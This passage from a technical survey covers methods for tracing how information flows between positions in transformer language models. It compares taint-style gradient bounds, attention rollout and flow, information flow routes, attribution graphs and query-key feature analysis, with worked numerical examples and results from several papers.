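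Software researchers have also tried numerical labels. Ryan, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients* that Boolean labels cause errors on complex programs partly because they don't show how much a flow matters. They replaced the labels with gradients, which they extended to operations that have no ordinary derivative. This improved the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed flows, by 20% on average over ordinary taint tracking.

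### What one head passes on

When a head at position $t$ reads from an earlier source position $s$, its input from $s$ is the normalized residual stream $\hat h_s$. Xu and colleagues ask how much the head's output $o_t$ changes when $\hat h_s$ changes very slightly and the head's other inputs stay fixed. The query comes from position $t$, so the change can enter only through the value $v_s$ or the key $k_s$.

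The effect through the value is easy to compute. The head multiplies $v_s = W_V \hat h_s$ by the attention weight $a_{ts}$ and then by $W_O$, so this effect is $a_{ts} W_O W_V$.

The key changes the score $z_s = q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}$. Raising one score in a softmax raises that position's weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial a_{ti}}{\partial z_s} = a_{ti}(\delta_{is} - a_{ts})$$

where $\delta_{is}$ is 1 if $i = s$ and 0 otherwise. To get the effect on the head's weighted sum of values, $\bar o_t$, multiply each of these changes by its value and add them up:

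$$\sum_i a_{ti}(\delta_{is} - a_{ts})\,v_i = a_{ts}(v_s - \bar o_t)$$

The attention weight appears as a factor here as well. Combining the two effects gives

$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial \hat h_s} = \underbrace{a_{ts}\, W_O W_V}_{\text{through the value}} + \underbrace{\frac{a_{ts}}{\sqrt d}\, W_O\,(v_s - \bar o_t)\,(W_K^\top q_t)^\top}_{\text{through the key}}$$

and the size of this matrix is at most $a_{ts}\,c_{ts}$, with

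$$c_{ts} = \lVert W_O\rVert\left(\lVert W_V\rVert + \frac{\lVert v_s - \bar o_t\rVert\,\lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert W_K\rVert}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The norm of a matrix here is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A head that gives position $s$ zero attention weight cannot pass on a very small change at $s$ through either the value or the key.

The head from the opening example, with values 10, 1 and 4 and a weighted sum of 8.4, shows both effects. Raising the third value by 0.1 raises the sum by about 0.01. Raising the third score by 0.1 lowers the sum by about 0.05, because the extra weight on the 4 comes mostly from the 10.

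Earlier bounds of this kind hold the attention weights fixed, so they include a source's effect on what a head copies but omit its effect, through the key, on which positions the head attends to. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) bounds the influence of an input token by summing attention-weighted paths through the layers, treating the weights as independent of the input. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) extends the result to several heads, and *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) derives a bound between any two layers, also with fixed weights.

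That omission may matter, because trained heads may still respond to a small change in score. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) shows that a softmax is most sensitive when its weights can be split into two groups with equal totals, even if the individual weights are very unequal, as with 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. Early in the training of three models with 774 million parameters, the average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but at least half of the sampled attention patterns in each layer stayed close to maximal sensitivity.

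### From one head to the whole model

To follow a source $S$ through many layers, Xu and colleagues give each position $j$ a taint $\theta_j^\ell$ at layer $\ell$. It starts at 1 for source positions and 0 elsewhere. Each layer then updates it:

$$\theta_j^{\ell+1} = \rho_j^\ell \sum_{i<j} g_{ji}^\ell\,\theta_i^\ell + \Lambda_j^\ell\,\theta_j^\ell, \qquad g_{ji}^\ell = \sum_h c_{ji}^{\ell h}\,a_{ji}^{\ell h}$$

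The term with $\Lambda$ covers taint the position already had. $\Lambda$ bounds how much the layer can amplify a change in the position's own stream, including through its query. The sum over $i$ adds what the position reads from earlier positions, and $g$ combines the reads of every head $h$. The constant $c$ is the single-head constant multiplied by the gain of the normalization at position $i$. $\rho$ bounds the amplification by the residual connection and feed-forward block that follow.

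This method has all the parts of a taint policy. Setting the source to 1 introduces the taint, the update propagates it, and a check compares the number at the sink with a threshold.

Their theorem states that, for every layer $\ell$ and position $t$,

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_t^\ell}{\partial x_S} \right\rVert \le \theta_t^\ell$$

where $x_S$ stands for the source's embeddings, and that this derivative is exactly zero if no attention route leads from $S$ to $t$. The proof goes layer by layer. At the input, the bound holds by definition. If it holds at one layer, the chain rule splits the derivative at the next into a part from the position itself and a part from each earlier position, and the gains bound every part.

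The theorem assumes that every layer is differentiable along the recorded pass, that normalization and feed-forward blocks treat positions separately, and that positions influence each other within a layer only through attention heads. Xu and colleagues proved it in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. For a standard stack of causal layers, they derive the other assumptions from the structure, so only differentiability has to be assumed. Their development also builds on the Lean proof of Štorek and colleagues to show that, for small noise, local flow is at most proportional to the square of the taint. The computer check covers the mathematics under its stated hypotheses and does not verify any deployed model, a limit that Štorek and colleagues also note for their own proofs.

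Zero attention weights are of limited use for ruling out routes, because a true zero arises only from the causal mask or a sliding window, and a tracer can read both off the architecture. A recorded zero may also be a rounding error, since numbers below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ become zero in the common half-precision format. Xu and colleagues recompute the weights in 32-bit precision to avoid this.

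The recursion also covers only a single pass over fixed text. When the model generates a token, the next position looks up that token's embedding, and a tiny change upstream usually doesn't change which token is chosen. The derivative therefore carries no taint through the choice, even if the source determined it. To follow state through generated text, a tracer needs another rule, such as treating a generated token as a new source whenever the taint at the position that predicted it exceeds some threshold.

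### An example with four positions

Suppose a model has two layers with one head each, and every gain ($\Lambda$, $\rho$ and $c$) is 1. Position 1 is the source. In layer 1, positions 2, 3 and 4 attend to it with weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02.

| Position | Taint at the input | Taint after layer 1 | Static label after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | tainted |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | tainted |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | tainted |
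| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | tainted |

In layer 2, position 4 reads positions 1, 2 and 3 with weights 0.01, 0.8 and 0.1. Its taint becomes

$$0.02 + (0.01 \times 1) + (0.8 \times 0.9) + (0.1 \times 0.05) = 0.755$$

The total gain from the source to position 4 is 0.755, so if the gains were accurate, a change of size 0.01 at the source could move the final vector at position 4 by at most about 0.00755. Of that total gain, 0.72 comes through position 2. Position 4 also reads the source directly once in each layer, but those reads together contribute only 0.03, so someone who looked only at them would probably dismiss the source. The static label would give no reason to check position 2 before position 3.

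In the café prompt, position 1 could be "9:40", position 2 the end of the first sentence, and position 4 the last token. The taint would be the same whether position 2 held 12:10 or only a copy of 9:40.

The update keeps one number per position and layer, so it doesn't have to list routes. Between two positions ten apart in Llama 2 7B, it covers all 4.6 million routes that pass through one intermediate position, and every route that passes through more. With several sources, a tracer runs the update once per source and gets a separate number for each source at every position. These numbers are a graded version of Denning's sets.

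Relays seem to matter less in practice than in this example. Xu and colleagues report that in Qwen3-8B, direct reads carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing a source span, though they don't describe how they measured this. Their tool, Sightline, uses only direct reads because adding one-stop relays did not make it more accurate. That is reasonable for deciding whether a prompt value reached the output, but less so for finding intermediate state, since a value such as 12:10 may sit at a relay. The median also gives little information about the calls where relays carry most of the effect. The prompts came from application code, and multi-step problems may rely more on relays.

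### Why worst-case gains make the bound loose

Setting the gains to 1 makes the example readable but discards the guarantee, which holds only when the gains are large enough to cover the worst case. With a gain of 2 per layer along every route, the 0.755 would become 3.02. Over 32 layers, the same gain would multiply every route by about 4.3 billion.

Real changes seldom grow like that, because a gain measures how much a layer stretches the direction it stretches most, and the next layer may shrink that direction. Suppose one matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next matrix does the reverse. Each has a gain of 10, so the bound allows a hundredfold increase, but together they leave every vector unchanged. The recursion also adds the sizes of contributions that may have opposite signs and cancel.

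The part of the bound that covers changes in attention is especially loose. Emadi's bound for a whole attention block separates this part from the part that covers values. With the dimensions of Llama 2 7B and normalized inputs of typical size 1, the attention part of each head's bound can equal the value part multiplied by 724 and by the norms of the query and key matrices. The constant $c_{ts}$ should give a tighter bound because it uses the recorded query and the recorded difference between $v_s$ and $\bar o_t$, while Emadi's bound uses the largest possible size of each.

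Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, show that composed bounds can be far from a model's actual behavior. They trained transformers while limiting the norms of the weight matrices, then multiplied and added the components' gains to bound the gain of the whole model. For a model with 145 million parameters that matched an ordinary baseline's accuracy of 39.4%, the bound was $10^{264}$, yet the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. They could keep the bound below 10, but accuracy fell to 21.2%.

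Their bound had to hold for all inputs, but the taint recursion has the advantage of needing gains only at the recorded input. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), standard attention usually has no finite gain that holds for all inputs, because the bound grows with sequence length and vector size. Researchers can also use the recorded attention pattern to tighten the gain at a given input. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) does this, and its bound was tighter than earlier ones on a large vision transformer reading 196 positions. But even tighter single-layer gains multiply across layers, so a large taint is weak evidence of influence. The ranking of positions may also be wrong, since the gains can be looser on some routes than on others.

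### Keys that redirect attention

Worst-case gains cause overtainting. The key can cause undertainting, because a source's content helps determine how much attention it receives. The closest software equivalent is Schwartz and colleagues' table lookup, where an input determines which entry a program fetches. The key term in the one-head bound covers this effect for small changes. It does not always cover larger changes, as Xu and colleagues prove with a head that reads only two positions.

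Suppose the source holds a number $u$ and its key gives it a score of $20u$. The other position always scores 0. The source's value favours "Yes" and the other position's value favours "No".

| $u$ | Weight on the source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (recorded) | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | No |
| 1 | almost exactly 1 | Yes |

In the recorded run, the head gives the source about two billionths of its attention. If the two values are the numbers 1 and −1, the slope of the head's output with respect to $u$ is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. Any practical threshold would discard the source, even though changing the source from −1 to 1 flips the answer. The theorem still holds because it limits only the response to very small changes.

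The 9:20 run of the café program hid a flow in a similar way. In *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues use the term "hidden implicit flows" for flows that arise from not executing a branch. In a transformer trace, a read with a weight of $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ has nearly the same effect as a skipped branch.

Covering such cases by rule reduces precision. Hough and Bell report in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* that tracking control flow in past work led to overtainting and made taint tracking dramatically less precise. In a transformer, a rule covering every read that could have been strong under some other source would have to label every later position, just as static labeling does.

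A source can also redirect attention after its influence has reached other positions. It may alter a relay's key, so that a head attends to the relay more or less, or alter the reading position's query, so that a head attends to a different position. For small changes, the recursion counts both effects, but it counts the query's effect inside $\Lambda$, as an amplification of what the reading position already holds. The resulting number doesn't show which position the head attended to or what it read there.

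In their data, Xu and colleagues found no case of a strong flow with only tiny attention weights. In Qwen3-8B, each of the 11,746 spans that reached the output received a weight of 0.01 or more from at least 11 of the 1,152 heads, and the median span did from over 1,000. This is good evidence about ordinary prompts, but much weaker evidence about prompts designed to evade a trace, or about influence that doesn't show in the output, which their labels would not have counted.

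Ruling out a hidden flow requires a bound on large changes, and so far such bounds exist only for very small models. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) call a model overwhelmed by a fixed text if no added string up to a given length can change its next token. Their algorithm bounds how far the token scores can vary over all such strings. If the bound is less than half the gap between the two highest scores, the top token cannot change, which proves that the model is overwhelmed. They tested the algorithm on a trained one-layer model, using fixed texts of up to 500 tokens and allowing only reorderings of a given string. They say the method extends to deeper models, but with bounds too loose to be useful.

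### Decay in state-space layers

Hybrid models break the theorem's assumption that positions affect each other only through attention. In a Mamba2 layer, a common kind of state-space layer, each head computes

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} K_{ts}\,x_s, \qquad K_{ts} = (C_t^\top B_s)\,\exp\!\Big(A\sum_{r=s+1}^{t}\Delta_r\Big)\,\Delta_s$$

leaving out a term that stays within position $t$. Here $x_s$ is what position $s$ writes, and $K_{ts}$ plays the part of an attention weight. The constant $A$ is negative, and the model computes each step size $\Delta_r$ from the input, so every position between $s$ and $t$ shrinks what $t$ receives from $s$.

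Xu and colleagues calculate separately what the write and the decay of a source position $s^*$ contribute. Removing its write changes $o_t$ by $K_{ts^*}x_{s^*}$, which resembles an ordinary read. Removing only its decay changes $o_t$ by

$$(e^{F}-1)\sum_{s<s^*}K_{ts}\,x_s, \qquad F = |A|\,\Delta_{s^*}$$

The sum contains only what earlier positions wrote and does not include $K_{ts^*}$. For the full stop that cut the state from 10 to 0.5, $e^F$ is 20. Without that decay, a later position would receive 20 times as much from the text before the full stop, an increase of 19 times the current amount.

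To first order, a source can reduce an attention head's weight on other positions only by drawing weight to itself, because the weights sum to one. The factor $a_{ts}$ also limits this effect. A taint rule for state-space layers would need a separate term for decay. A cautious rule would taint the whole state once it passes the source, including everything written earlier, and then every later position that reads the state. Applying the recursion to the attention layers alone bounds only the flow that passes through attention.

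*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) adapts a transformer test in which researchers cut selected attention links and observe the effect. The Mamba version blocks a token's information from all later tokens at once, which also changes the states in between, so it can't isolate the effect of blocking that information from just one later token.

### Why a label on a whole position is too coarse

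The recursion also overtaints because it assigns a single number to each position. In the four-position example, the layer 2 head might read only directions that the layer 1 head doesn't write to. Nothing from the source would then pass through position 2, but the recursion would still give 0.72 for that route. This is the error that Goguen and Meseguer found in flow analysis.

The composition score for this pair of heads would be zero, so a tracer could replace the heads' two separate norms with the norm of their matrices' product. But it would then have to evaluate routes one at a time. The recursion takes little compute because it merges all the routes that lead into a position, without tracking which directions they used.

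Positions in real models hold several kinds of content. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, studied instructions such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". They kept the cache the model had written and trained a separate reader on it, hiding the text describing the boxes' contents. The reader could still recover the contents involved in the swap from a single token that named a box. In Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered them from layers 12 to 15 of 32, at the same site as a record of where to look. The original model mainly used that record, which works like an address, rather than the contents.

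Suppose the source is the description of what Box F contains. The token that names the box holds information from that description, so its taint label is justified. A later position that reads only the address from that token would also get the label, even though it uses nothing from the description.

Finer methods trace directions within a position. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) looks for the contributions that caused one head to attend from one position to another. It splits the residual stream into what each earlier component wrote, uses the head's weights to pick out candidate directions, and scores the contributions along them with a gradient method. It then removes contributions one after another to find a small set without which the head would no longer attend to that position. This can separate an address from other content in the same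 vector, which a taint on the whole position cannot. Each analysis explains only one head and one pair of positions, so a tracer needs a way to choose among the millions of reads in a pass. The taint recursion could supply a shortlist.

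## Tracing with attention weights

Attention attribution drops the gains from the taint recursion and uses the attention weights alone as evidence of where information went. It takes little compute but gives no guarantee, because a weight measures how strongly a head read a position but not what it did with the vector there.

### From raw weights to rollout

The crudest version looks at one head. The tracer goes to the position where the trace ends and adds up that head's weights on the source span $S$:

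$$m_t^h(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ti}^h$$

Xu and colleagues call this sum the reading mass. Each head has its own sum for each reading position, and people often average these sums into one heat map. AttnTrace and AT2, two tools for finding the part of a prompt that a model used in its answer, compute more refined scores from the same attention weights.

Above the first layer, an attention weight on a position is not a weight on that position's token alone, because the vector there already contains information that earlier layers read from other positions. To measure how much this matters, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input token in turn and ranked the tokens by how much this affected the probability of the correct answer. In the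 first layer, the attention weights of the token that feeds the classifier had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this ranking (1 would be perfect agreement). In the other five layers, the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.29.

Their first remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights down to the input. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $W$ of attention weights, mixes in the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

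$$A_\ell = \tfrac12 W_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \tilde A = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents what each position keeps of its own stream. The entry $\tilde A_{t,s}$ is the share of position $t$'s final vector that rollout attributes to the token at position $s$.

The four-position example shows how this differs from taint. In layer 2, position 4 attends to positions 1, 2 and 3 with weights 0.01, 0.8 and 0.1, which leaves 0.09 for itself. The residual connection supplies half of the total, so position 4's own share rises to $0.5 + 0.045 = 0.545$. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so in layer 1 it keeps a share of 1.

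| Route from position 1 to position 4 | Taint | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Through position 2 | 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 |
| Through position 3 | 0.005 | 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.00125 |
| Read in layer 1, then kept by position 4 | 0.02 | 0.545 × 0.01 = 0.00545 |
| Kept by position 1, then read in layer 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 × 1 = 0.005 |
| Total | 0.755 | 0.19 |

Rollout halves every read so that each position's shares sum to one, and two halvings turn 0.72 into 0.18. The taint recursion keeps the residual stream at full strength and adds the reads on top, because it bounds how far position 4 could move when the source changes. A taint can therefore exceed 1, while a rollout share such as 0.19 can grow only if the shares of other tokens shrink. Rollout also assumes an equal split between the residual stream and the attention update, but in a real layer the update may be much smaller or larger than the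 stream.

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the same matrix entries as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow the network could carry from source to sink. A route contributes as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, position 2 contributes 0.4 instead of 0.18, and the total is 0.44. The amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout.

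In the last layer of the verb model, the correlation with the blanking test was 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for attention flow and 0.29 for raw weights. The gain over raw weights nearly disappeared on DistilBERT, a small pretrained model tested on movie-review sentiment. There, the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for attention flow and 0.09 for raw weights.

Both of these models let every position attend to the whole text. Abnar and Zuidema warn that a causal mask would bias their methods towards the first tokens. Suppose each of four positions attends equally to every position the mask allows. After two layers, rollout attributes 26% of position 4's vector to token 1, 19% to token 2 and 16% to token 3, even though the attention was uniform in both layers. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so none of its share moves to other tokens, and with enough layers token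 1 receives nearly all the attribution. Abnar and Zuidema recommend first normalizing by the number of positions each one can attend to.

Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, keeps each head's reading mass separate. When they instead averaged the heads within each layer, its score fell by 6.6 to 13.7 points out of 100 on the four models they tested.

### Counting what each read delivers

A head that splits its attention evenly between two positions may still take much more from one of them. In the opening example, the second and third positions had the same weight, 0.107, but their values were 1 and 4, so the third contributed four times as much. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector,

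$$\lVert a_{ti}\, W_O W_V \hat h_i \rVert$$

where $\hat h_i$ is again the normalized stream at position $i$. This catches a strong read of a near-zero value, which raw weights would report as important. It doesn't show whether the delivered vector mattered to anything downstream, and in Xu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B it made Sightline no more accurate. Sightline already learns from labelled examples how much each head's reads count, so the norms probably had little to add.

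Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, compare each delivered vector with the total it joins. Their graph has a node for the stream at each position after every attention block and every feed-forward block. The edges into a node are the vectors that sum to it: one for each head's read of each position, and one for the residual connection, or the feed-forward output and the residual connection. If vectors $z_1, \ldots, z_m$ add up to $y$, the importance of $z_j$ is

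$$\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j\rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. Take three vectors (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, −1), which sum to (4, 2). Their values of $p$ are 4, 3 and 0, so their importances are 0.57, 0.43 and 0.

The method builds the graph backward from a prediction:

1. Start at the top of the stream at the position that makes the prediction.
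2. Compute the importance of every edge into that node.
3. Keep the edges above a threshold $\tau$, and add the nodes they come from to the graph.
4. Repeat for each newly added node until none are left.

For the café prompt, the search would start at the last position. If it kept the attention link from there to the end of the first sentence, it would next trace what that position attended to, and might reach "9:40".

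Because the importances into a node sum to one, a threshold of 0.04 keeps at most 24 edges per node. This makes the graph readable but removes information that many weak reads carry together. The third vector in the small example changed the sum but gets zero importance because it points the other way, so a head that suppresses an answer can drop out of the graph. The method also treats the attention weights as constants, so it leaves out any effect a source has through keys and queries.

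Ferrando and Voita tested the routes on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the important heads for this task by replacing activations. The routes largely consisted of the same heads, plus some that were active on almost every prompt. These general heads disappeared when the results were compared with those for prompts that used three different names. Extracting the routes took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated replacement method. In Llama 2 7B, heads that read the previous token or join the pieces of a split word were important across many kinds of text, so they can be expected on most routes, whatever the source.

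### Whether attention explains an output

Researchers argued about how to interpret attention weights before today's language models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, produce one vector per word, and combine those vectors with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if the weights explained the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

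Neither held consistently. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Randomly shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the output. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and found very different weights for many examples. In one negative movie review, the model had attended strongly to "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction.

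Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the other experiments. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each example, so they had not shown that any trained model would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it unreasonable to demand a unique explanation.

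They ran four tests of their own:

- They fixed the attention to be uniform. On one news dataset the F1 score went from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model hardly needed attention there, and results about its weights say little. On medical records labelled for diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For records without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights less surprising.
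- They trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending differently. These models existed, but their weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.
- They gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes data, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.753, uniform weights 0.404, and weights from a model trained to attend differently 0.503. On a second medical dataset, the last kind did as well as the originals.

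Wiegreffe and Pinter's results show that trained attention weights contain information about which words matter. They don't show that a heat map of those weights explains why the model gave a particular answer, and Jain and Wallace's examples are still a good reason not to present it as an explanation.

Neither side tested whether attention weights can bound flow, which is the more useful question for tracing. A bound requires only that small weights limit how much information can pass. Large weights need not have large effects, as they must when weights are used to rank inputs by importance. Xu and colleagues present their routing bound as a limit on flow, not a ranking of importance. Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiment is not evidence against such a bound, because each vector in a recurrent network may already contain information from the whole sentence. Moving attention from one vector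 to another can then leave the output unchanged even though a great deal of information flows through both.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines instructions telling a language model not to produce a certain word, fits this distinction. In the cases where most failures occurred, the model gave the forbidden word in the instruction an average attention weight of 0.011 when it failed to obey and 0.012 when it succeeded. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads might still have behaved differently.

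Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head to test whether these tokens help relay context. Average attention to them rose by 16 to 24% at short range, but GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model predicted no better, and a 3-billion-parameter one seemed to do worse. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what their vectors hold, not through how much attention they get. However, their intervention was crude because it changed every head in the same direction, and they did not check that attention had also shifted at the longer distances where they saw no effect.

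### Strong reads that deliver nothing

Xu and colleagues prove that a head can have any attention pattern, including one that puts nearly all its weight on the source, and still pass nothing on. The simplest case is a head whose combined matrix $W_O W_V$ is zero. Another is a pair of heads with identical patterns and opposite matrices, whose outputs cancel exactly. So no formula based only on reading mass can give a positive lower bound on local flow.

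Their second result concerns any score that never falls when some head attends more to a span. Raw averages have this property, and so does the routing bound for direct reads when the gains are fixed. Suppose two heads read two one-token spans:

| | Span X | Span Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight in head A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Attention weight in head C | 1 | 0 |
| What head A writes | 0.6 × X's content | 0.4 × Y's content |
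| What head C writes | −0.6 × X's content | nothing |
| Total written | nothing | 0.4 × Y's content |

Both heads read X more than Y, so every such score ranks X at least as high as Y, even though only Y has any effect. No threshold can therefore discard X and keep Y. A method that removes all reads like those of X has to count attention from some heads as evidence against flow. It then no longer follows the order that the routing bound imposes, so the bound no longer justifies its decisions.

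With real prompts, too, models read text that does not affect their output. In one recorded call, the model read both the user's query, which determined its short answer, and a delimiter, which had no effect on the answer. Sightline, which can assign negative weights to heads, scored the query +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7. When Xu and colleagues ruled out negative weights, the chance that Sightline ranked a random true flow above a random unused span fell from 96.5% to about 92%.

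The most common unused read is probably from an attention sink, a position, usually the first token, that receives a lot of attention whatever it contains. (This is unrelated to the sink where a trace ends.) A head's weights must sum to one, so it must still attend somewhere when no position is relevant. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) compares randomly chosen heads with the heads that respond when researchers insert a vector representing a task. The random heads focused strongly on the first token and often did nothing. The responsive heads attended less to the first token and more to the final positions.

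A sink can distort a measurement badly. Dangal and Shakya found that attention fell steadily with distance, except at exactly 100 tokens. At that distance, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's attention was 3.7 times its level at five tokens. In their sampling, the position 100 tokens back was sometimes the start of the text. The café prompt begins with Anna's name, so if a model adds no start marker, a heat map could make her name look like the main reason for the answer. Sightline excludes the first position when it computes a span's share of the attention to the prompt. Weighting attention by the size of the values also helps if the sink's value is small.

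### Graphs with frozen attention

All the methods so far treat a position's vector as one unit, apart from splitting it by the component that wrote it. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, split it into features, directions that often correspond to a recognizable concept. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for the feed-forward blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder, in which only about a hundred features are active at each position. The nodes of a graph are the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs, together with error nodes for whatever the substitute gets wrong. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

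$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ (not an attention weight) and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every path between them through attention heads and residual connections. The sum is exact only because the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalization factors at their recorded values. Pruning then cuts the nodes to about a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behavior.

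If the transcoder had learned an "after noon" feature, a graph like this could show it at the end of Anna's first sentence and trace it to the answer. But the graph would describe the substitute model, which may reach the same result differently from the original. Without error nodes, the largest substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that the outputs of models with transcoders differ substantially more from the original model's than the outputs of models that keep only some of the original neurons.

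Freezing the attention patterns limits tracing across positions more directly, because the graph can't explain why the model attended to a particular position. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended there. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features near option B but left out how the model determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "essentially useless" for prompts where the interesting computation happens in attention. Later studies, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), still freeze the patterns because this makes the edges easy to compute.

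### Why a head looked where it did

The missing piece is the match between query and key. Before the softmax, a head's score depends on the streams at the two positions through a single matrix. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write each stream as a sum of features and multiply out:

$$\text{score} = \Big(\sum_i f_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j g_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j$$

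where the $f_i$ are the parts of the reading position's stream and the $g_j$ those of the position it reads, including an error term for each. Every term in the double sum is one pair of features that raised or lowered the score. Kamath and colleagues also work out how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph. Chains of heads would make this unmanageable, because their number grows exponentially with the layers between two features. They avoid the problem by finding features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. In exchange, the edges through feed-forward blocks are no longer exactly linear.

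On the Aunt Sally prompt, they found the two steps that the earlier graph had left out. Early heads copied the word "Aunt" onto the first "Sally", which then carried a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. When the researchers removed the feature from the keys of 3 to 10% of the heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names. The same effect took fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of all the others, and they suspect that some heads otherwise compensate for those that stop attending. Someone who cut a single read and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the read carried no information.

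Kamath and colleagues' most instructive example for tracing is the question of whether the color of a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if "red" replaces "yellow" in the prompt. Both answers trace back to features on "banana", and no clear difference between the two sets of features explains why the answers differ. The features are carried by different heads, with one group attending to "banana" when the color fits the fruit and another when it doesn't. The color therefore affects the answer by determining which heads read from "banana", which makes this an implicit flow. When they swapped the color features in the queries of these heads, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No".

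They had expected the model to determine the banana's color first and then compare, but found no clear evidence of that. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model also seemed to check the sum without first computing 23. It detected that 18 and 23 are five apart. The model may handle the café prompt the same way, in which case someone searching the cache for 12:10 would find nothing.

Other groups have found similarly compact mechanisms. In a model trained to use sparse attention, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) attributes 80% of the link between "large" features and the output "small" to five query-key pairs, which agrees with Kamath and colleagues' study of opposites. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into interpretable parts, some for categories of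 meaning and some for binding one item to another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks up the weight matrices instead of the activations. In one example, information about a closing bracket passes through a layer 1 head and then helps form a layer 2 query, which interacts with keys that respond to opening brackets and similar delimiters.

The attention a position receives depends on other positions' scores as well as its own, because the softmax makes positions compete. Kamath and colleagues' method lists the features that lowered the scores of other positions, but someone has to find the important ones by hand. The method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* accounts for the other scores by working with the final attention weight. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer, finds the signals that made each head attend,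 and repeats the analysis on whatever wrote those signals. For prompts like the one about Mary and John, the graphs averaged 215 edges in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method.

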